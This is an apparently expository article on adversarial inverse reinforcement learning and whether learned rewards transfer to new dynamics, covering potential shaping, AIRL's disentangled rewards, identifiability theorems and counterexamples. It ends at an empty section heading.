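# Transferring learned rewards to new dynamics: adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and disentangled rewards

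## Why a reward that explains behaviour in one environment can fail in another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what an agent does, and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations by a human or artificial expert and searches for a reward function that would explain them. IRL is appealing partly because the inferred reward might then be used to train an agent in a new environment, where the same actions have different effects. But the reward can fail badly there, even if it was inferred from unlimited demonstrations. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) attributes this failure to a known ambiguity in rewards and proposes a method, AIRL, to address it.

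Copying the expert's behaviour is simpler than inferring a reward, but the copy reflects what the expert did under the old circumstances, and a sensible expert would act differently under new ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism that economic models fitted to old decisions mispredict new ones, because people's decision rules change when their environment does. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a concrete case. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation, so past purchases alone are of little use for predicting the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences and computed how the market would settle at other tax rates. They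 found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher fuel tax could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. Rawat and Rust's other example is Google Maps, where researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

In both cases, the preferences had to hold outside the situation that revealed them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the underlying idea as treating the reward as "the most succinct and transferable description of a task". They also point out that many rewards fit the same behaviour in one environment but may lead to different behaviour in others.

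### The decision problem

The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the dynamics T(s'|s,a), which give the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. The reward may depend on the state alone, r(s), on the state and action, r(s,a), or on the next state as well, r(s,a,s'). Much of what follows depends on which of these forms a learner uses.

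A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V(s) is the expected discounted total reward from following the policy starting in state s. Its Q-function Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is how much better action a is than what the policy gets on average in that state.

A strict maximizer makes a poor subject for IRL. It typically takes one action in each state, which reveals nothing about how much worse the others were, and a reward of zero everywhere "explains" it perfectly, since every action is then optimal. Most of the theory here therefore assumes an entropy-regularized expert, who maximizes reward plus the entropy (randomness) of its own choices:

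E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

H is the Shannon entropy, with its weight set to 1 for simplicity. Once Q and V include the future entropy bonuses, the best policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), so the logarithm of each action's probability is its advantage. If one of two actions has a Q-value one unit higher than the other, the expert picks it about 73 per cent of the time. An observer can therefore infer differences in Q from how often the expert takes each action. Cao and colleagues note that, if the expert keeps revisiting every state, a long enough record determines both the policy and the dynamics, so the remaining ambiguity does not come from a shortage of data.

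### Potential shaping

It comes from a result about a different problem, reward shaping, which means giving an agent small extra rewards so that it learns faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Careless shaping can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

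Ng and colleagues found a form of shaping that never does this. Choose any function Φ of the state, a "potential", and replace the reward by

r̂(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

To see why the optimal policy stays the same, add up the extra terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃, discounting each step as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

When the discounted shaping terms γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) are added along a path, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. If γ < 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as n grows, so shaping changes the agent's total reward by −Φ(s₀). This change is the same for every path from s₀, so it cannot favour one path over another. Without discounting, the shaping terms around a loop sum to zero, so this kind of shaping gives a cyclist no reason to ride in circles.

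V(s) and Q(s,a) both fall by Φ(s), so the advantage stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal. The entropy bonus depends only on the policy, so the entropy-regularized expert also chooses actions with the same probabilities under r and r̂, and no number of demonstrations is enough to distinguish the two rewards.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any transformation other than shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive number can change the optimal policy in some environment. Multiplying the reward does change the behaviour of an entropy-regularized expert, whose choices become less random as rewards are scaled up. When the dynamics are known, more rewards fit the same expert's behaviour. The theory of learning from one or several environments covers this larger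 set.

### A three-state example

Fu and colleagues give a small example of this failure in an appendix. An agent starts in state S, where action a takes it to state A and action b takes it to state B. The only move from A or B is back to S. The true reward is +1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B, so the agent should always choose a.

We now apply the potential Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = −1, with γ = 1. This adds Φ(A) − Φ(S) = +1 to the reward for taking a from S. The reward for leaving A becomes 1 + Φ(S) − Φ(A) = 0. The reward has moved one step earlier, from leaving A to the action that leads to A.

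| State and action | Leads to, in source | Leads to, in target | True reward r | Shaped reward r' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, a | A | B | 0 | +1 |
| S, b | B | A | 0 | −1 |
| A, return | S | S | +1 | 0 |
| B, return | S | S | −1 | 0 |

In the source environment, where the expert gives its demonstrations, the true reward r and the learned reward r' both give +1 for a loop through A and −1 for a loop through B. The target environment swaps the two actions, so a leads to B and b leads to A. Under r, the better action is now b. But r' still gives +1 for a, so an agent trained on r' goes to B on every loop. After a hundred loops, its total is +100 under r' and −100 under r.

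The shaped reward still fails to transfer when we add discounting and entropy regularization. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards for a and b become +0.9 and −0.9, and an entropy-regularized expert in the source environment takes a on about 86 per cent of its visits to S under either reward. After the swap, the expert takes b about 86 per cent of the time under the true reward, but under the shaped reward it still takes a at that rate.

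### Where the failure comes from

Shaping itself survives a change of dynamics, because the telescoping argument does not depend on T and uses only the states that the agent passes through. Suppose the learned reward kept its dependence on the next state, so that it gave γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for whichever s' came up. In the swapped environment, action a would then reach B and earn Φ(B) − Φ(S) = −1, action b would earn +1, and the agent would correctly choose b. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the theorem of Ng and colleagues in this form: two rewards that differ by potential shaping have the same optimal policies for any dynamics. The discount factor does have to stay the same.

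What breaks is a reward with no place for the next state. A state-action reward r(s,a) can imitate shaping only by using the next state that the source dynamics would produce. For deterministic dynamics, with T(s,a) standing for the state that follows, this gives

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s)

The reward now depends on the old dynamics T. This does no harm in the source environment, where T(s,a) is the actual next state. In a target environment with dynamics T', the agent arrives at T'(s,a), but the reward is still calculated as if it had arrived at T(s,a). The reward therefore differs from a properly shaped one by γ[Φ(T(s,a)) − Φ(T'(s,a))] at each step, and these differences do not cancel along a path. In the example, the difference is +2 for action a and −2 for action b.

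Skalse and Abate note that averaging a reward r(s,a,s') over next states always gives an equivalent r(s,a), but only for one transition law. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) also attributes the mismatch to this dependence on the transition law. Fu and colleagues word their general claim less carefully, saying that a shaped reward r̂(s,a,s') can fail under new dynamics. For true next-state shaping, this contradicts the theorem they have just cited, but their example uses a folded reward, for which the claim is correct.

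Folding does not always lead to the wrong action. Suppose the three states are the same as before, with γ = 1, but the potential is scaled so that Φ(A) = k and Φ(B) = −k. After the swap, the folded reward gives 1 − 2k for a loop through A and 2k − 1 for a loop through B, so the agent still prefers A if k is below one half and prefers B if k is above it. Every value of k fits the source demonstrations equally well, so the expert's behaviour does not determine whether a learned reward will have k above or below one half. There is reason to worry that it will be above. In the original example k = 1, and the potential differs between A and B by 2, which is also the gap in the expert's value function. A learner that folds in the value function has learned the advantage, and an unrestricted state-action version of AIRL converges to the advantage, as the account of AIRL will explain.

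Keeping the next state in the reward does not fully solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate show that when the source dynamics are random, behaviour reveals only the average of r(s,a,s') over the possible next states. Rewards with the same average can conflict in another environment, even when they do not differ by shaping.

### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a reward that avoids these failures "disentangled". A learned reward r' is disentangled with respect to the true reward r and a set of dynamics if, for every T in that set, the two rewards have the same optimal policy:

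π\*(a|s) under r' and T = π\*(a|s) under r and T, for all s and a

An entropy-regularized agent has a unique optimal policy, which is the same under r and r' exactly when the two optimal Q-functions differ only by a function of the state, so that Q\*(s,a) under r' equals Q\*(s,a) under r minus some f(s). Subtracting f(s) shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, so it doesn't change the action probabilities.

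Whether a reward is disentangled depends on the set of dynamics considered. The folded reward in the three-state example is disentangled with respect to the source dynamics alone, but not once the set includes the swapped version. Next-state shaping is disentangled with respect to every T, with f = Φ. The definition is also all or nothing. A reward fails it whether it lowers the agent's performance in the target environment by one per cent or sends the agent to B forever. Fu and colleagues left a graded version to future work.

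Adding a constant to a reward never changes which policies are optimal, and theorems in this area usually allow for this with the phrase "up to a constant". If a fixed number c is added to every reward, the return of each path rises by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). With c = 5 and γ = 0.9, the increase is 50 for every policy under every dynamics. The shift is a case of potential shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in all states. Because this potential is the same wherever the agent lands, folding it into a state-action reward does no harm when the dynamics change.

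This relies on the continuing setting, in which the process never ends and all paths have the same length. In tasks that stop, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the totals of long episodes more than those of short ones. For example, without discounting, one route might finish in two steps with a total of 3 and another in ten steps with a total of 5. Subtracting 1 from every step changes the totals to 1 and −5, so the shorter route becomes the better one. The shaping theorem needs a similar condition in undiscounted tasks with an end state. Klassen notes that the potential at that state must be zero, which rules out any nonzero constant potential.

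## How AIRL works, and what its proofs establish

AIRL learns a reward and a shaping term together, then discards the shaping term. It is trained like a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces samples and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real data. In AIRL, the samples are transitions from the policy being trained, π, and the real data are the expert's transitions.

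### The training loop

Fu and colleagues start from a discriminator with a fixed form, which contains a learned score f and the policy's own action probability:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

D estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy π and record its transitions.
2. Adjust f by logistic regression, so that D is high on the expert's transitions and low on the policy's.
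3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D) for the policy's transitions.
4. Improve π on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

In step 2, Fu and colleagues also use policy transitions from the previous 20 rounds, because a score fitted only to the latest policy can lose what it learned from earlier ones.

D and 1 − D have the same denominator, so the reward in step 3 simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximizes f plus entropy. This is the entropy-regularized expert's objective with f in place of the true reward.

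Suppose that in some state the expert takes action a 86 per cent of the time and the policy takes it half the time, and that both visit the state equally often. The best discriminator's output, D, is 0.63 for a and 0.22 for the other action, b. The policy's reward is then +0.54 for a and −1.27 for b, so the policy shifts towards a. Once the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero for both actions.

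The discriminator in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed in 2016, also ends at 0.5 everywhere. GAIL puts no special structure on its discriminator, so the final discriminator contains no information about what the expert wanted. AIRL's discriminator formula includes π, so D = 0.5 only if exp f = π. The score f must therefore equal the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

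Finn and colleagues had earlier proposed a discriminator of this form for whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues found that it learned very poorly because its estimates varied too much, so they applied the discriminator to single transitions instead. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that this one-step version is a substitute that leads to the right objective for the policy, rather than the exact classifier that the trajectory version implies for a single transition.

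### Why an unrestricted score only copies the expert

At the end of training, the score is therefore the expert's advantage:

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')|s,a] − V(s)

This is the same kind of folded reward that failed in the three-state example. Its potential is the expert's value function V, and its expectation is taken under the source dynamics.

A short calculation shows how such a reward behaves elsewhere. Suppose an agent with the same entropy weight trains on log π_E(a|s) in a new environment. In each state, its expected reward plus entropy is

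Σ π(a|s) [log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s)]

with the sum running over actions. This is zero if π equals π_E and negative otherwise. The agent can earn zero at every step by repeating the expert's old action probabilities, and it cannot do better, wherever the actions now lead. So the learned reward transfers exactly as well as a copy of the expert's policy. Fu and colleagues report the same effect in their experiments, where this reward "simply encourages mimicking the expert policy".

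### Splitting the score

To separate the reward from the value function, Fu and colleagues give the score two parts:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The intention is that h absorbs the shaping and g is left as the reward to use in the target environment. Their Theorem C.1 says that this works if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and satisfy the decomposability condition, and training reaches the optimal f. In that case f equals the advantage:

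g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

Let Δ = h − V be the error in the shaping term. Rearranging gives

g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s')

The left side depends only on s, so Δ must have the same value at every state that can follow s. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can reach both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The decomposability condition requires all states to be linked. Δ then equals a constant c everywhere, which gives h = V + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c.

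The argument fails if g is allowed to depend on the action. Kang notes that any function h then fits perfectly, because g(s,a) can be set to log π_E(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s), where s' is the state reached by taking action a in state s.

It also fails without decomposability, as in the three-state environment of the previous section. A and B are linked through S, but S is linked to neither because A and B lead only back to S. Let γ = 0.9 and let Δ be 10 at S and 0 at A and B. The learned reward is then 10 too high at S and 9 too low at A and B. Because visits to S alternate with visits to A or B, these errors add the same amount to every path from a given state, so the expert's behaviour fits both rewards. But in a target environment where the agent can wait in S, waiting earns 10 per step under the learned reward and nothing under the true one. If the agent could also wait in S in the source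 environment, S, A and B would all be linked, and the demonstrations would rule out this error.

Theorem C.1 assumes that f is optimal and does not show that training finds such an f. Until the policy matches the expert, the optimal unrestricted f is log π_E(a|s) plus the log of the ratio of the expert's visitation frequency at s to the policy's. An f taken from unfinished training therefore partly reflects which states the current policy visits.

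### Random dynamics

Theorem 5.1 is a broader claim that covers any IRL method and does not require deterministic dynamics. Suppose the true reward r(s) and the learned reward r'(s) both depend only on the state, the source dynamics satisfy decomposability, and both rewards give the same optimal policy under those dynamics. By the theorem, r' is then disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

The two optimal Q-functions differ by some function f(s) (not the discriminator's score). Substituting this into the equation that defines Q gives

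r'(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s')|s,a] − f(s)

The left side does not depend on the action, so E[f(s')|s,a] must be the same for every action in s. Fu and colleagues infer that f has the same value at every possible successor of s, and then conclude from decomposability that f is constant. The first inference is valid for deterministic dynamics, where the expectation is the value of f at one state. It fails for random dynamics, where only the averages of f have to agree across actions.

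Here is a counterexample. There are three states and two actions, and the next state depends only on the action:

| Action | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, in source and target | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| b, in source | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| b, in target | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every transition is possible in the source environment, so all states are linked. But the agent enters state 3 with probability 0.2 whatever it does, so the reward there cannot affect its choices. Let the true reward be 1 in state 1, 0 in state 2 and −10 in state 3. At γ = 0.9, the expert chooses action a about 59 per cent of the time. It would behave the same way if the reward in state 3 were +10, so an IRL method could return that reward instead.

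In the target environment, b always leads to state 3. An agent with the true reward now picks b less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but an agent with the learned reward picks it more than 99 per cent of the time. Theorem 5.1 is therefore false as stated, although it holds for deterministic dynamics.

Random dynamics create a further difficulty for AIRL. Its score depends on which next state occurs, but the advantage does not, so the two generally cannot be equal. Fu and colleagues suggest viewing the score as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) instead builds a learned transition model into the shaping term. Kang observes that using the expected next value in the score removes the mismatch but does not make the reward unique. In the counterexample, the reward in state 3 would remain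 undetermined even with a perfect transition model.

### A condition that is sufficient

The equation for r' − r also gives a condition that guarantees transfer. Call f "invisible" if, in every state, its expected next value is the same for all actions. If the only invisible functions are constants, then r' and r differ by a constant and r' transfers. If some non-constant f is invisible, then r' − r = γE[f(s')|s,a] − f(s) is not constant, because it is at most −(1 − γ)M where f takes its maximum value M, and at least −(1 − γ)m, which is larger, where f takes its minimum value m. The demonstrations then fit at least two rewards that differ by more than a constant.

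Cao and colleagues proved this in matrix form. Let T(a) be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and fix one action a₀ for comparison. When a state-only reward explains the expert's behaviour, that behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if constant vectors are the only ones that every matrix T(a) − T(a₀) maps to zero. They note that Fu and colleagues did not state precisely what role actions play in decomposability, and that on some readings the condition is insufficient. In their counterexample, every transition is possible, so all states are linked, but there is only one action, so the expert makes no choices that could reveal the reward.

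They also proved that a simpler test, decomposability, is necessary and sufficient when the dynamics are deterministic, or when every state has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states. The counterexample above has three possible next states but only two actions. Adding a third action c with probabilities 0.59, 0.2 and 0.21 would be enough to identify the reward.

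However, the evidence would be weak. Raising the reward in state 3 by 10 would change the ratio between the expert's choices of c and a by only about 9 per cent, so small errors in estimating the policy would produce large errors in the estimated reward. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, the accuracy of the reward estimate depends on how well conditioned these linear equations are.

The general condition combines constraints from all states, so it can hold even when there are fewer actions than next states. Fu and colleagues' smallest experiment used random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. That gives 48 equations for the 16 values of f, and with random transition probabilities, the only solutions are almost always constant functions.

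Cao and colleagues' equations can also rule out a state-only reward. In the three-state counterexample, each action has the same effects in every state, so an expert with a state-only reward would prefer a over b equally strongly in every state. If an entropy-regularized expert chose action a 59 per cent of the time in state 1 and 80 per cent in state 2, its reward would have to depend on the action.

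### Must a transferable reward be state-only?

Theorem 5.2 is meant as the converse: a reward r'(s,a,s') that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. Next-state shaping contradicts this because it is disentangled for all dynamics. So does a true reward that depends on the action. If a robot's true reward penalizes the energy each movement uses, a learned reward identical to it transfers to all dynamics but depends on more than the state. Fu and colleagues' proof is the three-state example from the previous section, which shows only that one action-dependent reward fails.

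A narrower version is true. Suppose the learned reward has the form r'(s,a) and gives the same entropy-regularized policy as r(s,a) under all dynamics. For each T there is then a function f with

r'(s,a) − r(s,a) = γE[f(s')|s,a] − f(s)

Under dynamics in which every action leads to the same state, the right side does not depend on the action, so the difference between the rewards depends only on s. Under deterministic dynamics that satisfy decomposability, f is then constant by the earlier argument, and so is the difference. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) also concludes that, for state-action rewards, transfer requires recovering the expert's reward up to a constant. Theorem 5.2 therefore holds when the true reward is state-only and the learned reward has no access to the next state.

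A designer who restricts g to the state assumes that the true reward does not depend on actions. If it does, g cannot represent that reward.

### The proposed rank condition

Two papers led by Yangchun Zhang propose replacing decomposability with a condition on a single matrix, P, which contains the transition probabilities between states when the expert chooses the actions. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that AIRL recovers a disentangled reward if rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) calls this condition necessary and sufficient.

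They object that decomposability is too restrictive, unintuitive and hard to verify. That seems overstated for deterministic environments. In a maze where the agent can also stay put, each cell is linked to its neighbours, so any connected maze satisfies the condition.

The derivation starts from the equation in Theorem 5.1, with b written for r' − r. Averaging over the expert's actions gives (γP − I)f = b. According to the derivation, if γP − I has rank |S| − 1, the equation (γP − I)f = 0 has one free variable, and its solutions approach constants as γ approaches 1. Its conclusion is that f and b are constant.

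This does not follow, because b is unknown, and for any f, some b satisfies the averaged equation. The requirement that all actions give the same expected next value is what constrained f, and averaging over actions removes that requirement.

The limit as γ approaches 1 is also a problem. For any γ below 1, γP − I is invertible, so its rank is |S|, never |S| − 1. Rawat and Rust use this invertibility in the standard formula for a policy's value. At γ = 1, the rank condition means only that the expert's movements eventually settle into a single group of states.

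The three-state counterexample satisfies the rank condition. All rows of P are equal, so P − I maps only constant vectors to zero and has rank 2. But the reward in state 3 remains undetermined, so the condition is not sufficient.

Passing the test is not necessary either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give a transition matrix P that satisfies decomposability but fails their test. In it, states 1 and 3 lead only to themselves, and state 2 leads to each of the three states with probability one third. They conclude that AIRL cannot extract a disentangled reward there. But if state 2 has three actions, each leading to a different state for certain, the expert's indifference between them shows that all three states have the same value, so the reward must be constant. If each action instead led to all three states with equal probability, the expert's choices would reveal nothing about the reward. P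 is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can distinguish them.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also argue that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. They treat the unknown P as random, with every possible row of probabilities equally likely. A matrix's rank is the number of its singular values that are not zero, and these values measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. As the number of states grows, P − I has one singular value equal to zero, and the others differ from 1 by at most on the order of |S|^(−1/4), or around 0.1 for 10,000 states. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result. They infer that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL, not from AIRL's design.

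Each row of a large random P is nearly uniform, so the singular values are close to 1 mainly because I is subtracted. The relevant matrix is the difference between the transition probabilities of two actions. If each action's probabilities are drawn independently in the same way, this matrix almost always satisfies Cao and colleagues' condition, which supports recovery in principle. But with 10,000 states, the expected next values of f under two actions typically differ by only one or two per cent of the spread in f, so each choice by the expert reveals very little about the reward.

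## What theory says about learning from one environment or several

Restricting the reward to states does not help if the true reward depends on actions. Cao and colleagues worked out what one expert's behaviour reveals about a reward r(s,a) without that restriction. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the expert maximizes reward plus λ times entropy, and that the observer knows λ, γ, the dynamics and the expert's exact action probabilities. The rewards that fit are then exactly those of the form

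r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a]

where v can be any function of the state.

To see why any v works, set λ = 1. An entropy-regularized expert's value function satisfies

V(s) = log Σ exp( r(s,a) + γE[V(s')|s,a] )

with the sum running over actions. If we put v in place of V and use the reward above, the exponent becomes log π(a|s) + v(s). The probabilities sum to 1, so the right side equals v(s). The equation has only one solution when γ < 1, so v is the value function for this reward and π is the best policy.

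Any value function is therefore consistent with the behaviour. With ten states and four actions, the reward has 40 numbers but the action probabilities provide only 30 independent ones, so ten remain undetermined, one per state. Any two rewards that fit the behaviour differ by a shaping term included in r(s,a), the kind of difference that made the agent go to B in the three-state example.

Rewards that depend on the next state are even less constrained, because demonstrations constrain only their average over next states. Suppose an action leads home with probability 0.9 and into a ditch with probability 0.1, and an average reward of 0.9 fits the demonstrations. The reward could be 1 for home and 0 for the ditch, or 101.8 for home and −907.2 for the ditch. If the probability of the ditch rises to 0.2 in the target environment, the first reward averages 0.8 and the second −100. Other choices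 could produce any average in the target environment, so the demonstrations do not constrain the average reward of an action whose transition probabilities change.

Skalse and Abate proved that such data cannot guarantee the right optimal policy in the target environment, even if the dynamics differ in only one state. They also measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. Two rewards that fit the same demonstrations can be a distance of 1 apart in the target environment, however small the change in dynamics. This result allows rewards of any size, such as the −907.2 above.

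Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. If the learned reward contains shaping that uses γ₁ and the new agent discounts with γ₂, a term (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s') remains at every step. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, Skalse and Abate find no guarantee here either, unless actions have no effect on the next state.

### Adding a second environment

A second expert with the same reward, acting under different dynamics, can remove the remaining freedom. Let E be the matrix that copies v(s) to every action in s, and let P₀ and P₁ be the matrices that turn v into its expected next value in the two environments. These matrices have one row for each state and action, unlike the P of the previous section, which averaged over the expert's actions. Theorem 1 gives two expressions for the same reward:

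r = log π₀ + (E − γP₀)v₀ = log π₁ + (E − γP₁)v₁

Rearranging gives

(E − γP₀)v₀ − (E − γP₁)v₁ = log π₁ − log π₀

The observer knows the right side and has to solve for the 2|S| values of v₀ and v₁. Adding the same constant to both functions never affects the equation, so the rank of the combined matrix is at most 2|S| − 1. If it reaches this maximum, a constant is the only freedom left. If it falls short, some other change to the reward also fits both experts. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proved that two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

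rank [E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2|S| − 1

Cao and colleagues had already given an equivalent condition, but in a form that is harder to check.

In the three-state example, suppose one expert acts in the source environment and another in the version with the actions swapped. The second expert prefers b, which rules out the shaped reward that favoured a. But the rank is only 4, and the condition requires 5. Both experts alternate between S and one of the other two states, so neither can reveal the offsetting errors at S, A and B from the previous section. A third expert who could wait in S would reveal them.

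Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they have different discount factors. Rolland and colleagues found that this works exactly when the environment passes Cao and colleagues' test for identifying a state-only reward from one expert.

Rolland and colleagues show that some rewards cannot be identified from any number of experts whenever the state includes something that evolves by itself, such as the weather or the stock market. For example, adding a bonus for sunny days to the reward changes no expert's choices. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent in the target environment cannot affect the weather either. A learned reward transfers to a particular target if all rewards that fit every expert give the same best policy there. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions for this goal, which is weaker than identifying the reward.

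The requirement is stricter if the target is not known in advance. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers transfer to all dynamics within some distance of the source, however small, and to all limits on safety costs. The rewards that fit the demonstrations all give the right policy in these settings if and only if they all equal the true reward up to a constant. The proof constructs two nearby transition laws such that any other error in the reward gives a wrong policy under at least one of them. With an unrestricted r(s,a) and more than one state, demonstrations from a single expert are never enough to meet this condition. The result covers experts with entropy regularization or any other regularization that keeps every action's probability above zero.

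### When two experts are almost uninformative

All these results assume that the observer knows the experts' exact action probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the rank condition holds but a tiny error in those probabilities reverses the inferred reward.

There are two states and two actions, with γ = 0.9. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The learned reward has the wrong sign, with −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first expert's environment, actions have no effect. In the second expert's environment, taking action 0 in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β, which is 0.01 in the table. The table's last two columns show how often an entropy-regularized agent takes action 0 in state 0.

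| Environment | Chance that the next state is 0 | True reward | Flipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.75 always | 50% | 50% |
| Second expert | 0.26 after action 0 in state 0, otherwise 0.25 | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Target | 1 after action 0 in state 0, otherwise 0 | 21% | 96% |

The first expert's behaviour fits both rewards perfectly, and the second expert's fits the flipped reward almost perfectly, with a total loss of about 0.0001. Reliably telling 49.8 per cent from 50.2 per cent would take tens of thousands of visits to state 0.

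In the target environment, an agent trained on the flipped reward usually stays in state 0, although leaving once would earn it a reward of 1 at every later step. It loses about 9.6 in reward plus entropy if it starts in state 0 and nothing if it starts in state 1, so the average loss is 4.81, out of a best possible total of about 16.2. (As printed, the example makes the exception in the target environment at state 1, which would give a loss of about 1.1. The reported 4.81 matches an exception at state 0.)

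Yet the rank condition holds for every β above zero. The only reward changes that leave the first expert's policy unchanged are those that are the same for both actions. Of these, only constants also leave the second expert's policy unchanged, because any other change would affect its choice in state 0. An observer who knew both policies perfectly would therefore recover the reward up to a constant. Restricting the learner to state-only rewards, as AIRL does, would not help here, because the flipped reward is also state-only.

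### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace exact transfer with a graded version. A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of them, the best policy for the learned reward is at most ε worse than the best policy for the true reward, as measured by the true reward.

They also replace the rank condition with a measure of how differently two environments constrain the reward. Each environment has a set of reward changes that its expert's behaviour does not reveal, namely all those of the form (E − γP)v. This set is a subspace with |S| dimensions. Principal angles measure how much two such subspaces differ in direction. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on.

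Both subspaces contain the constants, so the first angle is always zero. The rank condition holds exactly when the second angle, θ₂, is greater than zero. In the two-state example, each subspace is a line once we set constants aside, and at β = 0.01 the two lines are about 0.37 degrees apart. Demonstrations from each expert confine the reward to a narrow strip around a line. The two strips cross at such a small angle that they overlap over a long stretch, which includes the flipped reward.

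Suppose that each expert's policy comes within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. The guarantee for two experts is that the learned reward is then ε-transferable to all dynamics, with

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

Here η and σ are constants that depend on the decision problem and the type of regularization. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times larger. At 0.37 degrees, the sine term alone multiplies ε̂ by almost 100,000.

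With Shannon entropy, the bound includes a factor exp(2R/(τ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward and τ is the weight on entropy. For R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 485 million. The bound grows as the expert becomes less random, because rare actions provide less information. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that these are worst-case bounds and may be loose. The formula is more useful for explaining what makes transfer hard than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

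With one expert, their guarantee covers only target environments close to the source:

ε = (2/η) max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max }

D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner allows, and the guarantee disappears as D grows. θ_max is the largest principal angle between the source and the target, which is small when their transition probabilities are similar. The guarantee is compatible with Skalse and Abate's negative result because it covers bounded rewards that do not depend on the next state.

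Both guarantees assume that the experts are entropy-regularized, or have a similar form of randomness, and that every policy visits every state often enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the two-expert case in a small grid world, where wind pushed one expert north and the other east. They varied the wind's strength and used 1,000 to a million demonstrations from each expert. Stronger wind made the second principal angle larger, and the learned reward then transferred better both to a south wind and to a windless environment with shifted actions.

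### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

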